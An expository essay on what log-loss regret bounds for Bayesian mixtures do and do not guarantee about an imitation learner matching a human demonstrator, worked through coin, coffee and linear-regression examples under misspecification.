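# What relative log-loss regret bounds show, and do not show, about imitating a human

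## What a log-loss regret bound compares

Imitation learning is machine learning that builds systems to act as a particular person or group of people would. A learner observes the person's choices and estimates how probable each next choice is. This learned predictor becomes an imitator when a machine samples choices from its estimates and carries them out. The person is called the demonstrator, but in mathematical work the word means the probability distribution behind the person's behaviour. Imitation is appealing partly because a machine that behaves as a careful person does ought to be about as safe as that person.

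A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that averages the predictions of many candidate models. A well-known theorem shows that it predicts any sequence of choices almost as well as the best candidate does, with no assumptions about the person making them. The theorem compares the mixture only with the candidates, not with the person, so whether an imitator behaves like its demonstrator still has to be proved or measured.

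### Log loss and the mixture

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses from a short list of options, and before each choice a predictor gives every option a probability. Its log loss on that choice is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person took. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth, and infinite if it was zero. The total loss is the sum of the losses on all the choices. Because the probabilities of the options taken multiply to give the predictor's probability for the whole sequence, the total loss equals minus the base-2 logarithm of that sequence probability.

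A model class is a set of candidate descriptions of the demonstrator. Each member of the class gives a probability to every possible sequence. Under one member the person might drink coffee on 60% of mornings and tea on the rest, whatever happened before; under another, coffee and tea might alternate. A Bayesian mixture puts a positive prior weight on each member, with weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the members' probabilities for a whole sequence x:

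mixture(x) = w₁·M₁(x) + w₂·M₂(x) + …

The mixture's probability for the next choice is its probability for the sequence extended by that choice, divided by its probability for the sequence so far. Members that gave the past choices a high probability then count for more, which is how the mixture learns. An old example is Laplace's rule, which Ryabko (2020) uses as a starting example in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*. Under this rule, if the sun has risen on k of n mornings, the probability that it rises tomorrow is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule is a mixture of all possible coins, weighted evenly over biases from 0 to 1. Ryabko points out that this model is plainly wrong for sunrises, which are not independent, and that forecasters often choose such models because they are easy to use.

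### The bound

Take any member M with prior weight w, and any sequence x.

1. mixture(x) ≥ w·M(x)
2. −log₂ mixture(x) ≤ −log₂ M(x) + log₂(1/w)
3. loss of the mixture − loss of M ≤ log₂(1/w)

The first line holds because the mixture's probability is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w·M(x). Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives the second line, and rearranging gives the third. The left side of the third line is the mixture's regret against M, so the line is a relative bound. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) give the proof in this form in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*.

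The limit is small. With a thousand members of equal weight, it is just under 10 bits in total, however long the run. Over 10,000 choices, that averages about a thousandth of a bit per choice. For a member with a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is still only about 20 bits.

Nothing in the three lines depends on who produced x. Ryabko, who derives the same inequality for expected losses, writes that it "may take some time to assimilate", because the constant depends only on the prior weight and not on the source of the data. The bound carries so little information about the person because it holds equally for a person, a thermometer and a stream of noise. It therefore cannot distinguish sources that the mixture predicts well from those it predicts badly.

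A guarantee that covers every source has to be relative in this way because no predictor has a low loss on every sequence. Ryabko shows this by constructing, for any predictor, a sequence that always takes the option to which the predictor assigns the lowest probability. With two options, that probability is at most one half, so the predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step, which is no less than it would lose by guessing evenly.

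### Entropy, gap and regret

To bring the person back in, let P be the demonstrator's distribution over whole sequences and Q the imitator's. Averaging Q's log loss over sequences that the demonstrator produces, then adding and subtracting log₂ P(x), gives

expected loss of Q = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

Here H(P) is the demonstrator's entropy, the expected loss of the demonstrator's own distribution. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). It is never negative, and it is zero only if Q and P are the same distribution. So no predictor can have an expected loss below the entropy, and the divergence is the amount by which a predictor's expected loss exceeds it. An imitator that behaves like the person has a small divergence.

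Now let M* be the member of the class closest to the demonstrator, the one with the smallest KL(P ‖ M). Adding and subtracting log₂ M*(x) splits the divergence again:

KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(P ‖ M*) + expected regret of Q against M*.

The first term on the right is the approximation gap. Expected loss is therefore the sum of the demonstrator's entropy, the approximation gap and the regret. The three-line bound limits the regret but not the gap, which depends only on the demonstrator and the class and so is the same for any learner.

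If the person and each member make independent choices, each with its own fixed probabilities, the gap over n choices is exactly n times the gap for one, while the bound on regret stays the same. As n grows, the regret bound per choice approaches zero, but the gap per choice, which the theorem does not bound, stays constant.

Suppose a person drinks coffee on 80% of mornings and tea on the others, independently from day to day. The class has two members, each with prior weight one half. One assigns coffee a probability of 60% each morning, and the other assigns it 50%. The 60% member is closer to the person's actual rate of 80%.

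| Part of the expected loss | Bits per morning | Bits over 1,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's entropy | 0.722 | 722 |
| Approximation gap | 0.132 | 132 |
| Regret against the 60% member | at most 0.001 | at most 1 |

After enough mornings, the 60% member has nearly all the weight. An imitator that samples from the mixture will then drink coffee on about 600 of the next 1,000 mornings, while the person would drink it on about 800. The person is almost certain to drink coffee on more than 700 of those mornings and the imitator is almost certain not to, even though the regret bound holds throughout.

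Regret can be negative, because a mixture can predict better than any of its members, so the divergence may be smaller than the gap, but the bound doesn't guarantee this. The loss an experimenter measures is the sum of all three parts, so an average of 0.855 bits per morning could also come from perfect prediction of a person whose entropy is 0.855 bits. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate estimate of the person's entropy, which is hard to get.

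### The misreading

The theorem shows that the imitator's loss per choice approaches that of the best model of the person. To conclude that the imitator comes to behave like the person, we would also need to know that the best model is a good one, which the theorem does not show.

The bound should be read as a conditional claim that if some member of the class predicts the person well, the mixture does too. Genewein and colleagues put it that way when they introduce their proof. *AIXI* is an idealised agent that plans with a mixture over all computable environments. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which describes a practical version of it, includes a theorem that bounds the squared difference between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, and attaches the same condition that the class must contain a good model. Predicting well has to mean having a small divergence from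 the demonstrator, because the best member of a class can still be a poor predictor, like the 60% member.

The phrase "Bayes-optimal" can encourage the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues train neural networks on sequences drawn from a mixture, so no predictor has a lower expected loss on those sequences than the mixture itself. A person's choices do not come from the designer's prior, so the expected loss on them is an average over P, and the optimality result no longer applies.

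### Two meanings of "the best member"

The closest member M* is chosen in advance, as the member with the lowest average loss over everything the demonstrator might do. One can also compare against the member that gave the highest probability to the actual sequence, chosen once the sequence is complete. If every member has a positive prior weight, the three-line bound covers both comparisons, because it holds for each member on each sequence. In each case, the w in log₂(1/w) is the prior weight of the chosen member.

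In a class such as "all coins", no single member has a positive weight, the regret grows slowly with the length of the run, and the choice of comparison changes the size of the regret. Suppose the class contains every rate of coffee drinking from 0 to 1, and the 80% person happens to drink coffee on 84 mornings out of 100. The 84% member's log loss on that record is about 0.76 bits lower than the 80% member's, even though the 80% member is the demonstrator's own distribution. The 84% member does better because it was picked in hindsight to fit chance variation in the record.

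Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, show how much average regret increases when the comparison member is chosen in hindsight rather than fixed in advance. For a bell curve of known width with d unknown means, the worst-case regret over a long run rises by d/2 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.72 bits for each unknown mean. They attribute the increase to the choice of comparison member, not to worse prediction. They support this by showing that the same higher regret appears when the source belongs to the class, if the comparison member can adapt to the observed sequence. The split into entropy, gap and regret requires a member fixed in advance, because a hindsight member can have an expected loss below the demonstrator's entropy, which would make the gap negative.

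### What realizability adds

Realizability is the assumption that the demonstrator's distribution is itself a member of the class. The gap is then zero, regret is all that remains of the divergence, and the bound becomes the guarantee that the misreading wanted:

KL(P ‖ mixture) ≤ log₂(1/w), for a run of any length.

If we add an 80% member to the coffee class and give all three members equal weight, the total divergence from the demonstrator is at most log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, however many mornings there are. This total sums one expected divergence per morning, so at most 158 mornings can have an expected divergence above 0.01 bits.

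Ryabko's version of the inequality covers both the realizable case, where the source is a member of the mixture, and the non-realizable case, where it is not. For data from any source, the mixture's divergence is at most that of any member plus log₂(1/w), where w is that member's weight in the mixture. If the source is that member, the member's divergence is zero and only log₂(1/w) remains. Ryabko also sets a different task for each case. In the realizable case the forecasts must converge to the source's probabilities, while in the non-realizable case they need only be not much worse than those of the best comparison predictor. He writes that where model assumptions fail, "nothing can be said about the quality of prediction". That is true of guarantees that rest on those assumptions, but his inequality still limits how far the mixture's divergence can exceed any member's.

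An obvious remedy is to enlarge the class, which up to a point raises the limit on regret only slightly. Doubling the number of equally weighted members adds 1 bit to the limit once, whereas the gap in the coffee example adds 1 bit of loss every eight mornings. The class does not always have to contain the person's exact probabilities. Ryabko notes that a mixture over coins with rational biases also predicts coins with irrational ones, because there are rational biases arbitrarily close to any irrational one. The total divergence can then keep growing, but more and more slowly.

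The remedy has limits. Ryabko proves that for some very large classes, every Bayesian mixture has regret that grows in proportion to the length of the run, even though some other predictor's average regret goes to zero. This is consistent with the three-line bound, which applies only to members with positive weight in the mixture. He concludes that it is better to choose a class large enough to include the source, even if that raises the best achievable loss.

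It may be impossible to include some sources in the predictor's class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AIXI, whose class is about as wide as anyone has proposed. AIXI is not a member of the class it averages over, so an environment that contains a second agent of the same kind falls outside the class. Any analysis that assumes the class contains the environment, an assumption called realizability, then stops applying. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on reasoners that are part of the world they model, makes the same distinction as the algebra. Without realizability, AIXI keeps its bounded loss relative to any computable predictor, but the existing optimality results for its actions require realizability. This matters directly for imitation because an imitator acts.

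The assumption is strong for a human demonstrator. Taken literally, it requires one member of the class to assign the right probability to every choice after every possible history.

### Regret when the class is wrong

Misspecification means that realizability fails. For this case, Feder and Polyanskiy define a predictor's regret as the largest expected excess of its loss over the loss of a member of the class, where the source P can be any distribution in a chosen family and the comparison member can be any member of the class. The optimal predictor minimizes this value. If the family of sources is the class itself, the result is the regret of the realizable case, and if the family contains every distribution, it is the hindsight regret. The family of all sources that make independent, identically distributed choices lies between these two.

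Their main result is that for the bell-curve class this middle quantity equals the realizable one, up to a term that vanishes as the run grows. Learning the best member costs almost nothing extra when the class is wrong. They also prove that, as long as the worst-case regret F is finite and every source in the family has a finite gap, a unique optimal predictor Q* exists, and that for every such source

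KL(P ‖ Q*) ≤ F + approximation gap.

This is the earlier split with the worst-case regret in place of the actual regret, and the gap is unchanged. A remark on the theorem gives a more extreme example than the coffee drinker. If the source has infinite variance, its gap to every bell curve is infinite. The expected losses of the best member and the predictor can both be infinite, yet the difference between them can stay bounded. The predictor then has small regret but infinite divergence from the source.

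A heuristic argument in the same paper suggests that sources close to the class drive up the worst-case regret, while distant sources have a vanishing influence on it. A low regret is therefore not evidence that the class fits the source.

Feder and Polyanskiy's optimal predictor is a mixture over the class with a correction for sources that very occasionally produce enormous values. Without the correction, the standard Bayesian mixture falls short of the optimum by a constant. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) restrict the predictor to ordinary mixtures, or weighted averages of members, which is what an imitator of the kind described here uses. They find that for smooth classes with finitely many parameters, its worst-case regret exceeds the realizable value by a fixed amount that does not grow with the run. When the class holds coins with biases from 0.25 to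 0.75 and the source may be any coin, the extra amount is about 0.3 bits. The best prior is the same as in the realizable case. They also cite an infinite-dimensional example in which the excess grows without limit, so the result needs its regularity conditions.

For a mixture-based imitator, this is a favorable result about learning, but it does not limit the gap between the person and the closest model in the class. A person who takes one of two options 95% of the time is 0.21 bits per choice away from the nearest coin in that class, while the 0.3 bits are a total for the whole run.

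The two quantities are furthest apart in Vituri and Feder's example with memory. The class contains all coins, none of which has any memory, but in the source each choice depends on the one before. If the person almost always switches between left and right, nearly all the uncertainty is in the first choice, and the demonstrator's entropy over 1,000 choices is close to 1 bit. The closest coin is the fair one, which loses 1,000 bits, about 999 more than the entropy. Laplace's rule, the evenly weighted mixture of coins, loses about 1,005 bits. Its regret over the entire run is under 5 bits, yet an imitator built on it picks left or right more or less at random, while the person almost always alternates. Vituri and Feder describe the fair coin as approximately fitting this source, which is true of how often each option occurs but not of the order.

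Vituri and Feder also consider the opposite habit, a person who almost always repeats the last choice. The fair coin is again the closest of the coins fixed in advance, and they calculate its divergence as n − 1 bits over n choices. The mixture does far better than the fair coin because a few repetitions shift its weight to coins that nearly always land the same way, so the regret is far below zero. They caution that regret measures a learner only relative to the closest member, however badly that member predicts.

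## Two biased-coin models imitating a person who chooses at random

Suppose an idealized person calls heads or tails 1,000 times, and each call is heads with probability 1/2, regardless of earlier calls. The model class has two members, both wrong. The tails-leaning model gives heads a probability of 1/3 on every call, and the heads-leaning model gives it 2/3. Each has a prior weight of 1/2. Simple arithmetic gives the exact entropy, gap and regret, and shows what the mixture does when it acts.

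### Losses on a single run

Take a run x with h heads and t tails, where h + t = 1,000. Multiplying the probabilities of the calls gives

heads-leaning(x) = (2/3)ʰ · (1/3)ᵗ = 2ʰ / 3¹⁰⁰⁰

tails-leaning(x) = (1/3)ʰ · (2/3)ᵗ = 2ᵗ / 3¹⁰⁰⁰

mixture(x) = (2ʰ + 2ᵗ) / (2 · 3¹⁰⁰⁰)

Since 1,000 · log₂ 3 is about 1,585, the log losses in bits are

heads-leaning model: 1,585 − h

tails-leaning model: 1,585 − t

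mixture: 1,586 − log₂(2ʰ + 2ᵗ)

The sum 2ʰ + 2ᵗ is larger than either of its terms, so the mixture's loss on the run is less than 1 bit above that of whichever model did better. This is the three-line bound with w = 1/2.

On a run with 520 heads and 480 tails, the heads-leaning model has a log loss of 1,065 bits, the tails-leaning model 1,105 and the mixture 1,066. On a run with 500 of each, all three have a log loss of 1,085 bits. The person's own distribution gives every run a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so its log loss is always 1,000 bits.

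### Losses on average

The person calls 500 heads on average, so each model has an expected loss of 1,585 − 500 = 1,085 bits. That is 85 bits above the person's entropy of 1,000 bits, or 0.085 bits per call. The two models are equally far from the person, so the approximation gap is 85 bits whichever one counts as the closest member.

The mixture's loss depends on the larger of the two counts, which is 500 plus the distance between h and 500. That distance averages about 12.6 (close to √(1,000/2π)), so the model that does better on the run loses 1,585 − 512.6 = 1,072.4 bits on average. The mixture loses up to 1 bit more than that model. The extra loss averages 0.95 bits because it shrinks when the counts are nearly equal, so the mixture's expected loss is 1,073.3 bits.

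The mixture's expected regret against either model fixed in advance is 1,073.3 − 1,085.0 = −11.7 bits, so it predicts better on average than both of its members. Its divergence from the person is still large, at 1,073.3 − 1,000 = 73.3 bits.

### When a mixture beats its members

On a single run, no Bayesian mixture has a lower loss than the member that did best on that run. The mixture's probability for the run is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. This holds for any class and any prior, but it is a fact about single runs and is easy to confuse with one about averages.

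In expectation, though, a mixture can beat every member fixed in advance, because the best member varies from run to run. The heads-leaning model does worse than its rival on about half of the person's runs. Using the better model on every run would save 12.6 bits on average, and the mixture achieves that saving minus a little under 1 bit. Choosing the best member for each run never gives a higher expected loss than using the best single member throughout. A mixture beats that single member when the gap between these two expected losses is larger than the mixture's expected extra loss relative to the best member on each run.

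*Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) gives a general condition that rules out negative expected regret for a mixture. The condition is that no weighted average of members has a lower expected log loss than the best single member. A mixture's prediction for the next choice is always such an average. The coffee example meets the condition because every average of the 50% and 60% members lies between those rates, so none is closer to the person's 80% than the 60% member is. The two coins violate the condition as much as possible, because their equally weighted average is the person's own distribution, heads with probability 1/2.

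This raises the question of why the mixture, which starts from that equal average, ends up 73 bits away.

### How the predictions leave one half

After h heads and t tails, the posterior odds of the heads-leaning model against the tails-leaning one are 2ʰ/2ᵗ = 2ʰ⁻ᵗ. Each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on h − t. The mixture's probability of heads on the next call is 1/3 plus one third of the heads-leaning model's weight.

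| Lead of heads over tails | Weight of heads-leaning model | Predicted probability of heads | Expected loss above entropy on the next call, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.630 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.657 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.666 | 0.085 |

A lead of tails gives the mirror image, with predictions near 1/3.

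The lead is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability, so its typical size grows with the square root of the number of calls. After 1,000 calls it averages about 25 in either direction, and a lead of 25 means odds of more than 30 million to one. The counts are equal before only about 25 of the 1,000 calls, so for most of the run the mixture predicts close to 1/3 or 2/3. All of its advantage over the two models comes from calls when the counts are nearly equal.

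Keeping both weights at one half would have matched the person exactly. The mixture doesn't do this because, as Minka (2002) points out in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, the method assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and the weights express only uncertainty about which one. He calls it "soft model selection". In his example, three circles each classify points imperfectly, but an equal vote among them is always right. The Bayesian average starts near the equal vote and gets worse with more data, as its weight moves to the circle most likely to have produced the data.

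The coin mixture's predictions also get worse as it is given more of the person's calls. Its expected loss above the entropy is zero on the first call and about 0.079 bits on the thousandth. This excess loss would total about 80 bits over a second thousand calls, compared with 73 over the first.

### What happens to the weights in a tie

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyse nearly the same case, a fair coin with models at 0.4 and 0.6. They calculate that both models keep a posterior weight between 1% and 99% in 27% of runs of 1,000 tosses and in 0.9% of runs of a million. In the limit one model has all the weight, and each is equally likely to be that model, although the data contain no information in favour of either. With coins at 1/3 and 2/3 the weights become extreme sooner. Both models stay between 1% and 99% only if the person calls between 497 and 503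 heads in 1,000 calls, which has a probability of about 0.18.

The tie need not be exact. When Yang and Zhu move the lower model from 0.4 to 0.42, it becomes the less wrong of the two and eventually gets nearly all the weight. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the model at 0.6 still has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of runs. They suspect that the same mechanism explains why Bayesian methods assign probabilities near 1 to doubtful evolutionary trees.

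Statisticians have known for decades that a posterior can behave this way. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameter values, which may hold more than one point when the model is wrong. He also gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over that set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that, for much larger model classes and under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates near the models with the smallest divergence from the source. The two coin models tie for the smallest divergence, so a result of this kind doesn't determine how the posterior divides its weight between them.

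The posterior never settles, because the lead of one model over the other follows a random walk that keeps returning to zero and, with probability 1, eventually reaches every size in both directions. The mixture will at some point put 99.9% of its weight on the heads-leaning model and later 99.9% on the other one, and it will keep switching, at longer and longer intervals. *Embedded Agency* lists endless oscillation of the posterior and uncalibrated probabilities among the problems that can arise without realizability. The mixture is poorly calibrated here too, since heads comes up only half the time on the calls where the mixture gives it a probability close to 2/3.

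An imitator can predict well even when the weights on its hypotheses are arbitrary. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2017) discusses a fair coin and two broad hypotheses, one covering every bias towards heads and the other every bias towards tails. He argues that the weights should ideally approach one half each, since both hypotheses are false and equally far from the truth. Instead, each weight is, in the limit, equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. But both hypotheses include coins arbitrarily close to fair, and the posterior over the coin's bias gathers around 1/2, so an imitator built on that class would predict the person well. The class with two coins has no member near 1/2, so an imitator built on it predicts badly.

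Adding the coins between the two models to the class is a simple fix. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin with models at 0.2 and 0.8, and note that the problem disappears if the class includes every coin between them. For the person here, an even mixture of all coins from 1/3 to 2/3 has an expected loss of about 2.4 bits above the entropy over 1,000 calls, compared with 73 bits for the mixture of two coins.

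Another repair changes how the weights are chosen. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) recommends stacking when the source is outside the class. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies stacking to statistical models generated by a language model, and describes it as choosing the weights whose averaged prediction does best on held-out data. After 520 heads and 480 tails, stacking would give the heads-leaning model a weight of 0.56 and so predict heads with probability 0.52. The Bayesian posterior gives that model all but about a trillionth of the weight.

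### Letting the mixture act

Suppose a machine now makes the calls. It samples each call from the mixture's prediction, adds it to the record as if the person had made it, and predicts the next one. With no earlier data, it first calls heads with probability 1/2. If that call is heads, the next is heads with probability 5/9, and further heads move the probability towards 2/3.

The probability that the machine produces a given run is the product of these predictions, which is the mixture's probability for the run:

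mixture(x) = ½ · heads-leaning(x) + ½ · tails-leaning(x)

Another machine could toss a fair coin once to choose one of the two models, then follow that model for all 1,000 calls. It would produce every run with the same probability as the first machine, so no test of the calls could distinguish the two. For instance, the probability that the first two calls are heads is ½ · 5/9 = 5/18 on the first machine and ½ · 4/9 + ½ · 1/9 = 5/18 on the second. Sampling from a mixture is therefore equivalent to drawing one model and following it throughout. If the machine has observed the person beforehand, it draws the model using the posterior weights.

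The person calls heads between 450 and 550 times with a probability of about 0.9986. The heads-leaning model averages 667 heads with a standard deviation of 15, and lands in that range about once in 80 trillion runs. By symmetry, the tails-leaning model is equally likely to land there. The machine follows one model or the other, so its probability of landing there is the same whatever the weights, and therefore whatever it saw the person do first. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Between the person and the machine, it is at least 0.998 out of a maximum of 1.

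Checking one call at a time would miss this, because across many machines started without data, any given call is heads exactly half the time, as it is for the person. But any two calls by the same machine agree with probability 5/9, against 1/2 for the person, and over 1,000 calls that slight dependence produces an excess of more than 300 heads or tails.

If the machine drew a new model before every call, always with equal weights, each call would be heads with probability 1/2, independently of the other calls. The imitation would then be perfect.

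Acting also removes the benefit of the 11.7 bits. Grünwald and van Ommen compare predicting with an average of models and predicting with one model drawn at random. They show that the expected log loss of the drawn model, averaged over the draw, cannot be lower than that of the best model. For the coins it is 1,085 bits whichever model is drawn. Averaging the models improves the forecast, but each run of the machine comes from a single model that is 85 bits away from the person.

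### The same class and a different person

If the person instead calls heads with probability 2/3, independently each time, and the class and prior stay the same, then the heads-leaning model is the person's own distribution, so realizability holds and the gap is zero. The lead of heads over tails grows by one every three calls on average. After 30 calls it is typically around 10, which gives odds of about a thousand to one in favor of the heads-leaning model.

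A machine that watches this person for 1,000 calls and then makes 1,000 of its own is almost sure to follow the heads-leaning model. The person and the machine then each have a probability of about 0.999 of calling between 617 and 717 heads. Without first watching the person, the machine would follow the tails-leaning model half the time, even though the mixture's divergence from this person over 1,000 calls is only about 1 bit, which is the extra expected log loss from having to learn which model is right.

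| Over 1,000 calls, in bits | Person who calls heads with probability 1/2 | Person who calls heads with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on regret | 1 | 1 |
| Demonstrator's entropy | 1,000 | 918.3 |
| Approximation gap | 85.0 | 0 |
| Expected regret | −11.7 | 1.0 |
| Divergence from the demonstrator | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The limit on regret is the same for both people, so it doesn't show which one the machine will imitate well. The actual regret is misleading, because it is lower for the person the machine imitates badly. Comparing the mixture with a predictor outside the class does reveal the problem. A predictor that gives both outcomes equal probability loses 1,000 bits on either person. The mixture loses 73 bits more than that on the first person and about 81 bits less on the second.

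## A regression mixture that predicts better than every model in it

Over 1,000 calls, the coin mixture beat both of its members by 11.7 bits on average. Grünwald and van Ommen found a larger lead in fewer than 100 observations with a mixture of linear regression models, which are among the most common models in statistics. While that mixture led in log loss, its squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class.

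### The data and the models

Regression predicts a number Y from a list of inputs X. For an imitator, X would describe a situation and Y would be the person's response, such as how far they move a slider. In the main experiment, a fair coin decides what kind of observation comes next. On heads, the inputs and the response are all exactly zero, which the authors call an easy point. On tails, the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and the response is

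Y = 0.1·(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise,

where the noise has mean zero and variance 1/20. A control experiment has no easy points and a noise variance of 1/40.

The class contains linear models that use the first p inputs, for p from 0 to 50. Each model predicts a normal distribution with mean β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ and a variance σ² that is the same for all inputs. The noise variance is constant in the control experiment but not in the main one, where it is 0 at easy points and 1/20 elsewhere. The class is otherwise correct, since it includes the true coefficients.

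The priors are standard ones that centre the coefficients on zero and give larger models less weight. Giving every p the same weight made no visible difference. The member with the lowest expected log loss uses four inputs and the true coefficients, so its forecasts are centred correctly, but their spread is wrong because its σ² = 1/40 is the average of the two true variances.

### A lead of more than 40 bits

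For a continuous response, log loss uses the predicted density in place of a probability. Densities can exceed 1, so a loss can be negative, and only differences between losses matter.

In theory, the mixture can fall slightly behind the best member. That member has six parameters (five coefficients and a variance), and for a class like this one the expected regret after n observations is at most about (6/2)·log₂ n bits, plus a constant. At n = 90 the logarithmic term is roughly 20 bits. But on the run that Grünwald and van Ommen plot, the mixture is about 43 bits ahead at that point, and it stays ahead until about 100 observations, when its behaviour changes abruptly. They call this lead hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data.

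As with the coins, the mixture beats only members chosen in advance. About 50 of the first 100 observations are noisy, so a model with 50 slopes, chosen in hindsight, can usually pass through all of them exactly. With σ² close to zero, that model gives the data a very high density. This count may also explain why the change comes near 100 observations, although that explanation is not in the paper.

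### How poor models average to a good forecast

Early in the run, the posterior favours large models with a small σ². Large models can fit the noisy points closely by adjusting their slopes, and they fit the easy points well whatever their slopes are, because all the inputs there are zero. Each of these models is poor on its own, because its slopes are wrong and its σ² is too small.

Their average is better because of where they agree. At an easy point, they all predict a response close to zero, so the averaged forecast is narrow. At other inputs, their different slopes give different predictions, which widens the average. For a given model size and σ², the variance of the averaged forecast at inputs x is

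σ² · (1 + x Σ xᵀ),

where the matrix Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. At an easy point, only the uncertainty about β₀ contributes. The averaged forecast therefore has a spread that depends on the inputs, as the source does and no member can.

Each halving of the predicted variance at an easy point reduces the log loss by half a bit. At the noisy points the mixture does worse than the best member, because its forecasts are centred on the wrong value. Grünwald and van Ommen examined a forecast after 50 observations, in a version of the experiment whose inputs are powers of a single variable. The mixture's advantage at easy points was larger than its disadvantage at noisy ones, and each kind of point comes up half the time, so its average log loss was lower than the best member's.

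Some averages of members come much closer to the source. One is the average of models with almost no noise, whose 50 slopes are the true ones plus independent random errors of variance 1/1000. It has almost no spread at easy points and a variance of around 50/1000 = 1/20 elsewhere, which nearly matches the source. Bayesian updating does not preserve this average, because it treats the errors as fixed for the whole run and so keeps only the slopes that fit the observations so far.

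Adding the coins between 1/3 and 2/3 fixed the coin mixture, but the regression mixture has the same problem even though its coefficients and variances already fill a continuous range. Learning as fast as with a correct model would generally require the class to contain every weighted average of its members. For regression, this means every blend of bell curves, which the paper describes as impractical.

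### The same posterior on other tasks

For a single member, a simple formula connects log loss in natural units with squared error:

expected log loss = expected squared error / (2σ²) + ½·ln(2πσ²).

A member with nearly the best log loss must therefore have nearly the best squared error. The same doesn't follow for the mixture, because the formula applies only to individual members and the mixture's forecast isn't close to any of them.

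With up to 100 observations, the mixture's squared error averages about three times that of the best member (around 0.075 against 0.025). Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.045. The mixture is also overconfident, since its squared error is larger than its own forecasts imply. In the control experiment, the same method with the same priors performs very well.

The mixture recovers with more data, but it needs much more when the class allows 100 inputs instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign that it would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited, though they do not prove it. They describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data cause the same problem.

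Another predictor draws a single model from the posterior and forecasts with it. Its log loss is terrible until about 100 observations, then almost as good as the mixture's. This score matters for an imitator that stops watching and acts on its own. As with the coins, an imitator that adds its own samples to the record behaves as if it had drawn one model and followed it throughout. If it stopped watching after 50 observations, that model would probably have wrong slopes and too little noise, even though the mixture's forecast had the best log loss available.

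### What the lead is evidence of

If some member M produced the data, the average of mixture(x)/M(x) over M's runs is at most 1, because weighting each ratio by M(x) leaves a sum of the mixture's probabilities. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 exceeds 2ᴷ with probability at most 1/2ᴷ, so this is also the most likely the mixture can be to beat M by more than K bits. For a lead of 43 bits, the bound is about one in ten trillion, so the lead is overwhelming evidence that the best member did not produce these data.

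In practice nobody knows which model is best. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest a check that doesn't require knowing this. It adds up the difference between the expected loss of a model drawn from the posterior and the loss of the mixture. The difference is zero when all the models with posterior weight agree about the observed response. For countable classes, and under conditions that this regression does not meet, they prove that someone who trusts the class and prior should expect the total to grow very slowly. For a fair coin and two models that give heads probability 0.2 and 0.8, they argue the total grows much faster, with the square root of the number of tosses.

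If a mixture gains no lead over the models in it, that is not evidence that the class is right. For the person who almost always alternates between left and right, Laplace's rule never gains a large lead over the fair coin, yet it is about 1,000 bits away from the person.

A lead gives a lower limit on the approximation gap. The gap plus the expected regret equals a divergence, which cannot be negative, so an expected lead of 40 bits means that every member is at least 40 bits from the source. The lead gives no upper limit on the gap, and it does not show how far the mixture is from the source. In this experiment the mixture gained its 43 bits even though both distances are infinite. The source's answer is exactly zero at every easy point, and a bell curve, or any average of bell curves, assigns probability zero to any single exact number. The same effects appeared on a smaller scale when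 the easy points had a small spread of their own.

### A posterior that never finds the best classifier

The regression mixture eventually recovers if the number of inputs has a finite limit. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford prove that a mixture never recovers in a more artificial problem. They start with classifiers, which are rules that answer yes or no to each example, and turn each one into a probability model by making the common assumption that its chance of error is the same on every example.

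In one version of the construction, a single good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, and infinitely many bad ones are each wrong at a higher rate e. The bad classifiers err only on "hard" examples, where each is wrong with probability 1/2, so a fraction 2e of the examples must be hard.

1. After m examples, a given bad classifier has been right every time with probability about 2 to the power −2em.
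2. The first classifier to be this lucky is therefore about 2 to the power 2em places down the list. Under a prior that falls off slowly, roughly as one over the position, its low prior weight costs about 2em bits.
3. The good classifier has a small, fixed prior cost, but its errors cost it about 0.722 bits per example, or 0.722m bits in total.
4. The lucky classifier has the larger posterior weight whenever 2e is below 0.722, so whenever e is below about 36%.

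The lucky classifier will make mistakes on new examples, but by then another bad classifier will have made none, so the posterior keeps moving from one bad classifier to the next. Predictions based on the posterior are wrong on nearly 36% of examples however much data there is, compared with 20% for the good classifier.

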